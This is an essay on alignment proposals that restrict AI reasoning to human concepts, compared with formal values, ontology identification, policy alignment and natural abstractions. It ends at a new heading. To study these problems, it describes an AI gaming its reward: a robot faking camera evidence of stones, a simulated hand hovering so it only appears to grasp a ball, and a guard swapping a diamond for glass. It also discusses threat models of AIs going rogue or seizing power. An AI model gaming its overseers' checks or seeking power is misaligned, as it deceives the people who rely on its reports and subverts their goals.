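# Restricting AI reasoning to human concepts, and how this differs from writing human values in machine-readable form

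## Two ways to connect an AI's thinking with human values

Concept restriction is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An AI would reason only in human concepts, the categories people use to sort, predict and talk about things, such as "diamond" or "harm". People could then read the AI's plans, and the AI would interpret instructions the way the people giving them meant. A different proposal leaves the AI's reasoning unrestricted and changes how its instructions are written. People would express human values in a language with exact rules of interpretation, such as mathematics, logic or code. Values written this way are called formal values.

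Both proposals address the same problem. An AI can aim only at things that are in its own model of the world, and that model may not contain what people care about in any form they would recognise.

### Concepts, ontologies and internal representations

In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) describes concepts as elements of thought that a thinker can recombine. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can reuse either in a thought about penguins or aeroplanes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*, philosophers still dispute what kind of thing a concept is, but it is fairly uncontroversial that concepts matter for categorising, inference and decision-making. Someone who has the concept "diamond", for example, can pick diamonds out, expects one to scratch glass, and can ask a jeweller for one. Alignment researchers can mostly work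 without resolving the dispute about what concepts are.

An ontology is the set of things and categories that a mind or a program uses to describe the world. Two observers can have different ontologies even when they see the same scene. In a well-known experiment by Jean Piaget, an adult pours liquid from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one, and a young child insists that the tall glass now holds more. The adult has a concept of volume, while the child judges by height. If they have to share the liquid, they will also disagree about what a fair share is, even though both want to be fair. Human categories also do not simply copy physics. People experience hues as a circle, with violet next to red, while the wavelengths of light run along a line. There is no obvious reason why a machine with different sensors would arrange hues in a circle.

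An internal representation is the pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for something while the model computes. Word vectors are a simple case, and Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used them to introduce the subject. As Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, explains, a program can assign every word a long list of numbers and adjust the lists while it learns to tell valid sentences from invalid ones. If it has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject the same sentence with "her", it needs some way to keep track of gender. After training, the lists turn out to obey, roughly,

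vector("woman") − vector("man") ≈ vector("queen") − vector("king").

Gender appears as a direction in the space of numbers, though nobody programmed it in. An observer finds it only by comparing many words; the list of numbers for "king" looks like noise on its own.

### The diamond

A person who tells an AI to protect a diamond thinks of the diamond as a single object, but the AI's model of the world may contain no such object. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025) illustrates this gap with two programs. One treats the diamond as a basic object, while the other, which is more capable, models the world as clouds of atoms. Someone then has to find out which part of the second model is the diamond, a task known as ontology identification.

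Q Home, a pseudonymous writer on alignment, lists five candidates for what a person might care about here:

- images of diamonds
- the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds
- the individual atoms inside them
- the individual photons that bounce off them
- the quantum entanglements between their atoms and the atoms of other objects

Whether the AI guards the diamond's image or its atoms makes little difference until a thief swaps the diamond for a good glass copy. The image on the security camera then stays the same while the carbon leaves the building, so an AI whose goal was tied to the image would conclude that it had succeeded.

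The problem extends beyond diamonds. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) uses the stock example of a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips. The machine can count paperclips only if its model of the world includes them, and the essay argues that we largely don't know what it would mean for a model to represent paperclips, let alone to keep representing them as the model changes. The severity of the problem depends on how much an AI's ontology differs from ours, and informed people disagree about how much it will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, expects an AI to be "utterly alien on a staggering scale", in a passage that John Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects more overlap and considers this difference a main source of their other disagreements.

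Concept restriction would deal with the diamond by changing how the AI thinks. Its designers would build or train it to reason with the same category "diamond" that people use, which excludes the glass copy and a photograph but includes the same stone in a new ring. The order can then stay in plain English. If the AI plans to move the stone to a safe, the plan is expressed in terms of the stone and the safe, so a guard can check it.

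The formal remedy changes how the value is written. Q Home quotes Yudkowsky's sketch of what an exact description of diamond might look like. It would direct a search through the AI's model for things composed of six smaller things X, near six Ys and six Zs, where each larger thing shares Xs with four others like it in a tetrahedral arrangement. The Xs are electrons, the Ys and Zs are protons and neutrons, and the larger thing is a carbon atom. Carbon in that arrangement is diamond. Because the description doesn't use human words for any of these things, the search could in principle find diamond in any sufficiently detailed model, whatever labels the model uses.

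This exact description leaves out the roughly one in a hundred natural carbon atoms that have seven neutrons, though a longer formula would fix that. A more serious problem is that it describes a material, while the owner wanted a particular stone kept safe. If the AI ground the stone to powder, nearly every atom would still have its four neighbours, so the formula would register almost no loss, but the owner would have lost the diamond. Whoever writes the formula must also specify the stone's shape and size, how much wear is acceptable, and what makes it the same stone from one day to the next. The human concept settles most of these cases without anyone having to list them.

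Sotala's case for concept restriction starts from the problem that well-being, unlike diamond, has no crystal structure by which to define it. In the abstract of his 2015 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, he states that fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights "cannot be given an explicit formal definition", so designers must find some other way to instil them. This is an assumption, and anyone who works on formal values has to deny it or find a way around it.

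### Sotala's proposal

Sotala's posts started from a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The three considered controlling an AI with rules such as "stay within this lead box here", but doubted that anyone could define the box rigorously. They then considered having people tell the AI which behaviour is good or bad and letting it work out the rest. They worried that the AI might generalise wrongly, since children generalise correctly from such feedback partly because of a genetic design that humans share and the AI would lack.

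Sotala thought this might be too pessimistic. Perhaps the brain forms its concepts by fairly simple rules that engineers could copy. Or perhaps a given task and kind of data favour one way of organising the data, so quite different learners end up with similar categories. In either case, feedback about what counts as leaving the box would reflect a certain way of seeing boxes, which the AI could also learn.

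To check this, Sotala borrowed a method from neuroscience, multivariate cross-classification. Volunteers look at pictures of apples and bananas in a brain scanner, and a machine-learning classifier learns to tell from their brain activity which fruit they are seeing. The volunteers then touch apples and bananas. If the classifier, which was trained only on brain activity from sight, can still identify the fruit better than chance, the brain's representations of seeing and touching a fruit have something in common.

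The method also works between people, to a limited extent. In a 2011 experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues, volunteers saw tools and dwellings both as written words and as line drawings. The researchers trained a classifier on the word responses of all but one volunteer, then used it to sort that volunteer's responses to the drawings. It reliably distinguished tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12 volunteers. Sotala read this as a sign that people of similar background share a roughly similar space of concepts, which seems fair. But tools and dwellings are very different concepts, and the method still failed for a third of the group. Distinguishing more similar concepts, such as a diamond and cut glass, would be much harder.

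Sotala then proposed putting an AI in the place of the left-out volunteer. Researchers would record a person's brain activity and the AI's internal activity for the same concepts and place both in one shared space. Translation programs already did something similar with English and Mandarin. Once programmers had forced known pairs of words together, pairs the program had not been given also ended up close to each other. If a person's brain activity for "cat" mapped to the AI's representation of "cat", the person and the AI would have similar concepts, at least in that region of the space.

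The last suggestion turns the test into a training method. The AI would learn to make predictions under an added constraint: a classifier that had learned from human brain data must be able to find the right concepts in the AI's internal representations. Sotala put this in words only. A machine-learning engineer would probably write it as

total loss = prediction error + λ × (error of the brain-data classifier on the AI's representations),

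where training tries to make the total as small as possible, and λ sets how much accuracy the designers will give up for similarity to people. A classifier that expects brain scans cannot read a network's numbers directly, so something has to convert one into the other, and I suspect that much of the difficulty hides there. A flexible enough converter could make quite different concepts look alike.

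Sotala acknowledged that even if the approach succeeded completely, an AI could understand exactly what people mean by "protect the diamond" and have no motivation to do it. The plan was to give the AI a human-like understanding first and then state its goals in terms of that understanding. In reply to a commenter, he called the approach "hacking at the edges" and said it was not a complete solution.

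According to *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, recommended $20,000 for a project on the idea that would combine a literature review with experiments. Sotala made little progress because he was unsure how to test the hypothesis. Sotala (2019) later gathered the four posts into a sequence, with a summary that describes concepts and ontologies as tools for achieving our values.

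### A loose family, in strict and weak versions

Other people have since reached similar ideas in different ways. In 2022 Paul Bricman proposed "representational tethers", which would push a model towards internal representations that survive translation into human terms and back. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who came to the subject from computer science and psychology, proposed in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) that a model with human-like representations would learn human values more easily. Q Home's 2025 posts start from the claim that people can care only about things they could in principle comprehend or affect. These authors share no method or agreed test, so their work does not form one research programme. The proposals also differ in how much engineering supports them. Q Home reports having no mathematical or programming skills, and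 describes the 2025 proposals as conceptually simple rather than practical.

Proposals to restrict AI reasoning to human concepts differ most in what they would forbid. A strict version would allow only human concepts anywhere in the AI's reasoning. Q Home comes close to this, because most of the argument assumes that the AI builds its concepts in a special language that lets people measure each concept's complexity, and that it cannot think in any other language. Among the weaker versions, Sotala's training constraint would favour human concepts without banning others, and Bricman's tethers would let a model use an unfamiliar concept if it can be put into human terms.

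Strictly limiting an AI to human concepts first requires deciding whose concepts count, because people don't all share the same ones. A diamond turns to graphite when heated enough without air. A chemist has the concepts to predict this, but many diamond owners don't. Traditional Pacific navigators steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars, but some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge. Q Home uses a broad standard, under which a caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms in his spear because he knows how the spear normally behaves, even though he has never heard of atoms.

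The choice between strict and weak versions is largely a trade-off between assurance and ability. If the strict rule could be enforced, a guard who understood every permitted concept would know that no plan for the diamond relied on any other concept, but the AI might be much less useful. A commenter on Q Home's post objected that an AI which stays within such limits and still does valuable work is "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem". Q Home more or less agreed, but replied that the post also gives a principle for designing the language and reasons to think it would suffice. Weak versions keep more of the AI's ability, but the dangerous part of a plan may lie in the concepts that nobody recognises.

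Some people doubt that safety requires human-like concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motivations "need not be fully or even especially human-like" in their concepts, as long as they produce safe behaviour on every dangerous input the AI actually meets. On that view, an AI guarding the diamond could think of it in any terms, as long as it never took an opportunity to go rogue.

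## Why human concepts might make an AI safer

Besides readable plans and instructions that keep their ordinary meaning, supporters of concept restriction hope that the AI would lose its strange ways of satisfying an instruction. Written out as an argument, the case runs roughly like this:

1. People can check a plan only if they have the concepts it uses.
2. "Protect the diamond" keeps its ordinary meaning only for a listener who sorts the world much as the speaker does.
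3. Strange ways of satisfying an instruction depend on concepts or details that people don't ordinarily think with.
4. Engineers can build a useful AI that reasons only in human concepts.
5. So engineers can build a useful AI whose plans people can check, which takes instructions in their ordinary sense and which cannot satisfy them in strange ways.

The first two premises are fairly easy to accept, and the fourth is an engineering question. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Q Home has argued for at length.

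### From what people can grasp to what an AI may do

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* starts from the claim that people, by default, care only about variables they could in principle easily comprehend or control. A variable is anything about the world that can change, such as the position of a ball or the number of atoms in a stone. Being able to follow how a thing normally behaves is enough, as with the caveman's spear. Q Home's reason is partly historical. Things that were too hard for people to follow or influence could not have become values in the past, and new values grow out of older ones that resemble them. For instance, people came to care about real strawberries because they already cared about how strawberries look and taste.

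The next step puts the variables in order. Designers choose a few properties that make something easy to follow. A green ball is easy if it moves without teleporting, turns smoothly, travels slowly and has few parts. Every other variable, including those that nobody can observe directly, gets a place according to how well its behaviour fits these properties. The result is a sequence

V₁, V₂, V₃, …, Vₙ

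from the easiest variables to the hardest. Actions form a similar sequence, and a variable is easy to control if it changes along with a simple action. Q Home calls this definition incomplete and accepts that squeezing several properties into one scale involves arbitrary choices.

Of the five things a diamond's owner might care about, images of diamonds and the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds are at the easy end of the ordering. Single atoms are harder because they are so small, photons are harder because they are so fast, and quantum entanglements are hardest. This rules out the last three, but it doesn't settle whether the owner cares about the image or the stone, a difference a thief can exploit by replacing the diamond with a glass copy.

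Q Home's own comparison has the same gap. A player who wants infinite lives in a video game can search the computer's memory for the number that stores them, discarding every number that doesn't fall when a life is lost or rise when one is gained. This often leaves two numbers, the real count of lives and the count on the screen. For diamonds, Q Home would continue the search with a series of models, each using slightly harder variables and predicting better than the last. The diamond itself should then appear in a later model as the physical cause of the diamond-shaped patches in an earlier one.

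The last step turns the ordering into a safety rule, under which an AI may pursue its goal only through variables up to some point Vₖ. If someone tells it to make all cars pink, it may use spots of paint, but it may not steer individual water droplets through the air so that the cars merely look pink. The rule allows pink cars to surprise drivers who notice them, but the AI may not use the colour to influence drivers subliminally. Q Home claims that an AI within the limit cannot satisfy a goal literally while missing its point, unless something else starts to work through harder variables, which the AI could notice. This assumes that someone chose the goal with at least minimal competence and that the surroundings are fairly stable.

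### Stones under cameras

Q Home's main example is a superintelligent robot that has to put stones in a pile while cameras watch it. The robot's score depends on being seen to collect stones, but its operators want an actual pile. The robot can earn the score by walking around and picking up stones, which involves only its own position and the positions of the stones. It could also hack the cameras and feed them fake video, which involves manipulating much harder variables. If the limit falls between the two, the robot has to collect the stones to earn its score.

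Someone else might hack the cameras instead. Real stones would then suddenly stop affecting the score, and the robot could report the change or stop it. Sometimes the job requires hacking, for example when the stones belong to an enemy who guards them with cameras. The operators could then allow the harder variables in that one place, and the robot would have to keep the effects from spreading.

Q Home sees the same pattern in speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible and often exploit glitches. Glitches tend to leave traces. The character moves abnormally fast, or the player does something that looks pointless, such as hitting a wall repeatedly. Sometimes a series of innocent moves has an effect that the game's ordinary rules can't explain. A player who stays with the easy variables can still become an expert, but not by exploiting glitches.

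But some cheats need only easy variables. The robot could hold a photograph of a large pile in front of the lens. Similarly, in a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This trick required only the positions of a hand and a ball, which are very easy variables. Q Home could reply that a score based on one camera fails the test of minimal competence. But then whoever designs the score must foresee all the simple cheats, and the limit on concepts prevents only the complicated ones. That would still be useful, since people are better at foreseeing tricks with familiar things, but the limit would not stop an AI that had to keep a diamond on camera from replacing it with glass.

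Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, raised a different problem in the comments on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*. People and AI systems may not share the same scale of complexity, so a plan could be simple in the AI's terms and complicated in ours. How easy something is also depends on the available technology. Pink paint seems simple because shops sell it, but an AI starting from nothing might learn to manipulate people's minds before it could rebuild the industry that makes paint. If holograms became as easy to get as paint, a rule that favoured easy methods would let the AI use them.

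Q Home replied that there are several scales, but that people and AI can share any of them if designers start with properties that are plainly easy for people and relax them gradually. Q Home added that the AI may use complicated processes to make paint if it can keep those processes almost perfectly separate from people. That condition is demanding, because a factory that affects nobody except through its paint is hard to picture and even harder to verify.

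### Do people value only what they can comprehend?

Other commenters rejected the first step. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, also an alignment researcher, thinks that many human values are provisional and point at things people never fully understand. For example, a friend is another mind who can always surprise you, which is part of the point of having one. Fun, too, involves novelty, so it depends on what a person does not yet understand.

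Q Home thinks that when people seem to care about something incomprehensible, they care about properties of it that they can understand. One example is the random-number generator in a video game. Players don't understand the generator well enough to want it to show a particular value at a particular moment, but they can want the game to keep its current generator. Similarly, people can want a friend to stay alive and remain the same person without having a theory of how the friend's mind works.

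Benson-Tilsen thought this described only how values work over short periods. An AI that could kill everyone would have to do a lot of novel thinking, and human values would have to keep their meaning throughout. Benson-Tilsen also doubted that anyone could tell which concepts an AI was using, since some other structure, a conceptual Doppelgänger, might serve the same function unrecognised.

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, offered a more everyday counterexample: good food. For thousands of years people picked the foods they liked, tried new ones and improved their recipes, all without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain. Q Home answered by separating three things that a person might care about:

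- having certain taste experiences
- having particular chemicals produce those experiences
- keeping the present connection between foods and tastes as it is

Only the second requires chemistry. Q Home also proposed counting the brain's machinery for judging food as part of a person's ability to comprehend, just as someone who owns an oracle could count it among their problem-solving abilities. Manheim disagreed, because people use that machinery without comprehending it. People can judge the dishes in front of them without knowing what they would think of dishes far outside their experience, and their guesses get worse as the dishes get less familiar.

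Manheim seems to have the stronger argument, although a weaker form of Q Home's claim survives. If "comprehend" includes any judgement a brain can produce, it is hard to deny that people value only what they comprehend. But "delicious" then counts as comprehensible even though the rule behind it may be enormously complicated, which undermines the idea that a few simple properties can order everything people value. Q Home acknowledges this and settles for a more modest aim, in which the AI would only have to leave people's brains and food supply alone while it did something else, without learning what makes food delicious. This might be enough for an AI that guards a diamond, but it is much less useful for one that has to cook dinner.

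### Checking an AI that knows more

The commenter plex liked the idea of limiting an AI's concepts but expected it to make the AI much less powerful. Q Home hopes to recover some of that power with a chain of models. The first uses only the easiest variables. Each later model uses slightly harder ones, and the model before it checks its plans. People would inspect the simplest models themselves. The last model would be at least as intelligent as a human and could contain knowledge that people don't have.

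It isn't obvious how a simple model could check a plan that it doesn't fully understand. Q Home compares the model to a patient who knows nothing about the body. The patient can still use a warning that something incomprehensible is about to kill them, or that a doctor must change something incomprehensible to prevent it. And if the doctor wants to change something in the patient's body but admits to never having considered whether the change is necessary, the patient has reason to distrust the doctor.

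In the diamond example, a procedure would have to match the single object in the simpler model to a cloud of atoms in the next model. The simpler model could then check which plans would preserve the diamond and whether a plan does anything unnecessary to it, though Q Home concedes that the second check is probably hard. The comparison with the patient also works only if the doctor is honest. Q Home wants automatic matching between neighbouring models to guarantee that honesty, but the matching relies on an ordering that still has no precise definition, and Q Home doesn't know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks.

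### Whose beliefs should judge a plan?

An AI that knows more than its owner may also disagree with the owner about what a plan would do. Abram Demski, writing from MIRI in 2018, argued in *Policy Alignment* that the AI should then go by the owner's beliefs as well as the owner's values. The usual idea, value learning, is that an AI works out what people value and pursues it in the light of its own, presumably better, beliefs. The two rules differ in one term:

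value learning: choose the action a that maximises Σ P_AI(s | a) × U(s)

policy alignment: choose the action a that maximises Σ P_human(s | a) × U(s)

The sum is over possible world states s. U(s) is how much the person values state s, and P(s | a) is the probability of s if the AI takes action a.

Suppose an AI is guarding a diamond and concludes that the vault will probably burn down. It estimates that the diamond has a 10% chance of surviving in the vault and a 60% chance if dropped into the harbour for divers to recover. The owner agrees about the harbour but thinks the vault is 99% safe, and there is no time to discuss it. Under value learning, the AI drops the diamond into the harbour, whereas under policy alignment it leaves the diamond in the vault.

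Demski has a technical reason for not separating beliefs from values. An owner who never insures the diamond against floods may think floods are very unlikely, or may hardly care about a diamond once the city is under water. Either would explain the choice. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker showed more generally that different combinations of probabilities and values can lead to all the same decisions. So an AI that learns only from choices, even hypothetical ones, cannot separate a person's values from their beliefs, and policy alignment doesn't require it to.

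One objection is that human beliefs are often bad. A commenter imagined an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how, and argued that it should buy the ticket whatever its owner thinks. Demski replied that the owner judges a policy, meaning a rule for what the AI should do if it ever has certain evidence. An owner who trusts the AI's beliefs about lotteries will approve a rule that tells it to buy in such cases, but one with good reason to distrust them won't, and then the AI shouldn't buy. Likewise, the diamond's owner could approve in advance a rule that the AI should move the diamond whenever reliable sensors indicate a fire. The AI may also use an algorithm that people trust more than themselves.

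This answers much of the objection, but some problems remain. The AI has to estimate what people believe and would approve of, and it may get this wrong. Human beliefs are also incoherent in places, so there must be some way to choose which ones to take seriously. And the evidence in a policy may include data that no human could follow, which makes it unclear what the owner is supposed to judge. Demski suggests having the AI work with compact, abstract descriptions of its policies, but is not entirely satisfied with this answer.

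*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses the problem that people who evaluate an AI may misunderstand what it did and therefore give misleading feedback. The paper proposes to model what the evaluators believed and interpret their feedback accordingly. In the robot-hand experiment, praise for a hand that hovers in front of a ball would then count as evidence that people value grasping and thought they saw it. This approach models false beliefs to help recover the values behind the feedback, whereas Demski's AI would act on the beliefs. The paper also analyses when the feedback still fits more than one set of values.

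Demski later regretted framing the argument around beliefs, because this made it easy to imagine that an AI's beliefs are about the same things as ours, only more accurate. An AI with a different ontology may have no belief about "the diamond" at all. Under policy alignment, the AI would then use human concepts to judge a plan but could devise the plan in any terms. This is a much weaker restriction than making it think in human concepts throughout.

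### Human-like minds are not automatically good

In a later draft, Q Home placed these ideas in a broader category. Most alignment plans let an AI become capable in whatever way works, then try to direct its abilities toward a good goal. Q Home would rather find a special, human-like way of reasoning that is closely connected with the goal from the start. On this view, what people value is tied to how they think about it.

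One commenter objected that humans aren't aligned by default either. Psychopaths reason in human ways, and the commenter suspects they show human thinking without the mechanisms that produce empathy. Q Home accepted that human-like reasoning might not be easier to align. But they argued that if someone knew how to make an AI reliably care about a chosen thing, even money or paperclips, and understood why the method worked, that person would already have solved several hard problems, including ontology identification.

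Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align a future AI that works like a brain, runs into the same difficulty. He treats humans' innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point. Even a sufficiently human-like AI "would certainly need to have good prosocial motivations", he writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, and how to write code that produces them is an unsolved problem. Concept restriction would achieve less than Byrnes wants, because it copies human categories without the drives. A burglar who plans to steal a diamond thinks entirely in human concepts, and a readable plan would help prevent the theft only if a guard was there to read it and stop him.

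In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same distinction between human-like concepts and human goals. He calls a motivation human-like if human concepts structure it, so an AI that maximised paperclips would qualify if it understood paperclips exactly as people do. Carlsmith is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives, and that such AIs would take over and create a world of no value to us.

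Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be alien but thinks the conclusion depends on what people ask of the AI. If the AI is meant to run the universe according to its own values, small errors could be disastrous. If it is meant to follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, an approximate concept may be enough. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation that matters, and in a way that leads it to seize power. Two people's ideas of honesty also differ a little, and we often trust both.

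It also matters how strongly the AI optimizes for the concept. Sorting cat photographs takes a less exact concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible, because searching for an extreme tends to turn up cases where the concept is slightly wrong. Carlsmith hopes that an AI can use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest actions without trying to be as honest as possible.

This weakens the case for strict concept restriction, but human concepts are still desirable because alien ones make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. Carlsmith calls reliance on poorly understood alien drives "an extremely scary situation". Human concepts don't guarantee safety, however. An AI forbidden to lie, in exactly the human sense, might still find a way to take power without lying.

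Some human concepts also give little guidance in the situations a powerful AI would face. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) uses the example of manipulation. Brainwashing counts as manipulation, but people have no settled view about emotional rhetoric, and an AI that could predict and steer human reactions far better than any advertiser would constantly face much stranger cases. It could not always ask people for guidance, because it might know that their answer would depend on how it phrased the question. It would therefore have to extend the concept to new cases in ways that people would endorse. Carlsmith suspects that the right way to do this depends partly on human psychology, and that there is no objectively correct answer for the AI to discover.

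## Whether AI systems form human concepts on their own

The drawbacks of restricting an AI to human concepts depend on which concepts it would form anyway. If ordinary training already produces something close to "diamond", the restriction mostly excludes concepts the AI would rarely use. If training tends to produce other categories because they predict better, designers have to counteract that tendency, and every gain in accuracy may move the AI back towards the concepts they want to exclude.

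### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The optimistic answer is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of minds learning from the same environment will form roughly the same concepts, because the environment favours certain ways of summarising it.

The way babies learn words is some evidence for this. They learn a new word from a handful of examples, too few to rule out every odd thing the word might mean. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) infer that children narrow down the possible meanings almost entirely before they hear the word. But two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, so shared experience alone doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when one mind can be sure that another shares its concept in some form.

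Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, called a latent. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means that once you know Λ, learning one part gives you no further information about the other. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means that either part alone is nearly enough to work out Λ.

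For example, suppose Alice flips a bent coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is approximately a natural latent for the two batches. If she knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. She could also estimate the bias from either batch and get nearly the same answer. A complete record of the first batch would satisfy mediation too, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch.

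Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts, it must determine Alice's natural latent. Bob might think about the shape of the bend and never about percentages, but the shape determines the percentage. Roughly, this is because Bob's latent must capture whatever both batches have in common, including the bias. Alice has this guarantee only if her latent can be recovered from each batch alone, because Bob could use the raw record of either batch as his latent.

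The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose all biases were equally likely beforehand, and Alice notes only which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch then leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her note, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the note.

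A diamond looks like a good candidate for a natural latent. Any chip of the stone reveals the same arrangement of carbon atoms, and for someone who knows that arrangement, the atoms' vibrations at one end give almost no information about the vibrations at the other. The stone also keeps its shape for years, while the vibrations change constantly. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever some features of a system last and information about the rest is quickly lost. On this theory, an AI and the diamond's owner could well share a concept of the material and a concept of the particular stone.

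The theorem does not establish the whole hypothesis, however. Many pairs of things have no natural latent. The theorem also applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, but an AI that predicts much better than its owner will disagree with the owner about many things. Even where Bob's latent determines Alice's, working out Alice's from Bob's might take an enormous amount of computation.

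### What follows if the hypothesis fails

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien ontologies at about 10–20%. If he is right, then in the extreme case a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit in the AI. People then couldn't give the AI human values, or even tell it to do what they mean, because their words would have no accurate counterpart in its ontology. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would preserve its own version of "humans" and might replace us with something that fits that version but takes fewer resources. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would at best find rough correlations that fail in new situations.

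If people nevertheless built superhuman AIs that pursue goals in such terms, Wentworth would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable. He calls this version oversimplified. He thinks the translation would actually exist but be long, so engineers would need great precision to instil it. An AI told to protect a diamond might then guard something that matches the diamond in every training example but not during a robbery.

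Restricting an AI to human concepts seems to have a drawback whether or not AI systems form those concepts on their own. If they do, the restriction takes away little of the AI's competence, but people also need it less. If they don't, readable plans would be far more valuable, but the restriction would remove the concepts on which much of the AI's competence depends.

The hypothesis could also hold for concepts like diamonds but not for values. Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts of what one can do with things, and the least in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Ease isn't a feature of the environment, and an AI with nothing like effort may have no such category. He considers both human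 values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective. If he is right, this is a particular problem for Q Home, whose safety rule orders everything in the world by how easily people comprehend it.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that an AI that has to predict people will need a fairly explicit model of what they value, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. Another thought that a person could learn what an alien species values, or finds easy to understand, by studying it from outside.

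These replies make it plausible that a capable AI would have concepts of human values. But it would have them as facts about people, much as an anthropologist knows a village's taboos without following them. The commenter who made the argument about prediction saw no reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble ours. For concept restriction, this means that the AI may have a concept of "harm" without using it to plan.

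### Comparing the concepts of people and models

Researchers have mostly measured the overlap on everyday objects, where the hypothesis should do best. A common test is to show three objects and ask which is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave this test to ChatGPT-3.5, using descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using pictures. They collected about 4.7 million choices from each model, covering 1,854 objects, and compared them with a similar number from 12,340 people.

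They then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict the choices. Each object gets a score on each dimension, and objects with similar scores tend to be paired. For both models, 66 dimensions were enough, and people could label most of them easily. Some were categories such as animals and food, and others were properties such as hardness and value.

Of the 66 dimensions, 42 of Gemini's and 31 of ChatGPT's correlated above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. People had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had. ChatGPT separated livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks, where people used broader categories. Both models are several generations old, so these figures don't show the limit of what current models can do.

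Text alone seems to be enough for much of this overlap. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer concepts from context. The models' internal representations converged on a shared structure that predicted human judgements and resembled patterns of human brain activity.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) found only a partial match between human categories and the internal representations of more than 40 models. The human data came from three classic 1970s psychology studies, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fit into 34 categories, such as furniture or birds. The researchers clustered each model's representations of the items and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer.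 BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so one might expect a model to represent "robin" as closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2. An AI could therefore be roughly right about what counts as a diamond but poor at telling ordinary diamonds from borderline ones, where an instruction is most likely to go wrong.

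Shani and colleagues suggest that people and models make a different trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a set of categories with

L = I(X; C) + β × D,

where lower is better. I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. D is the average spread of the items within their categories, and β sets how much the spread counts. Sorting eight stones into two groups of four gives 1 bit, while four groups of two give 2 bits but should put more similar stones together. The models' clusters consistently scored better than the human categories. The paper concludes that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that help them reason flexibly.

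Part of the models' advantage comes from the clustering algorithm, though, which chooses groups to minimise the spread that D measures. Nobody designed the category "furniture" to do that. Models that scored better on L also didn't tend to do better on a standard knowledge test. So the result is weak evidence that an AI must abandon human categories to become more capable.

The paper's data on training are more encouraging, at least for one model. In 57 snapshots of OLMo-7B, the match with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 training steps. It then improved slowly until the last snapshot, at 557,000 steps, while the model reorganised its layers and became more efficient.

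### Training on human judgements

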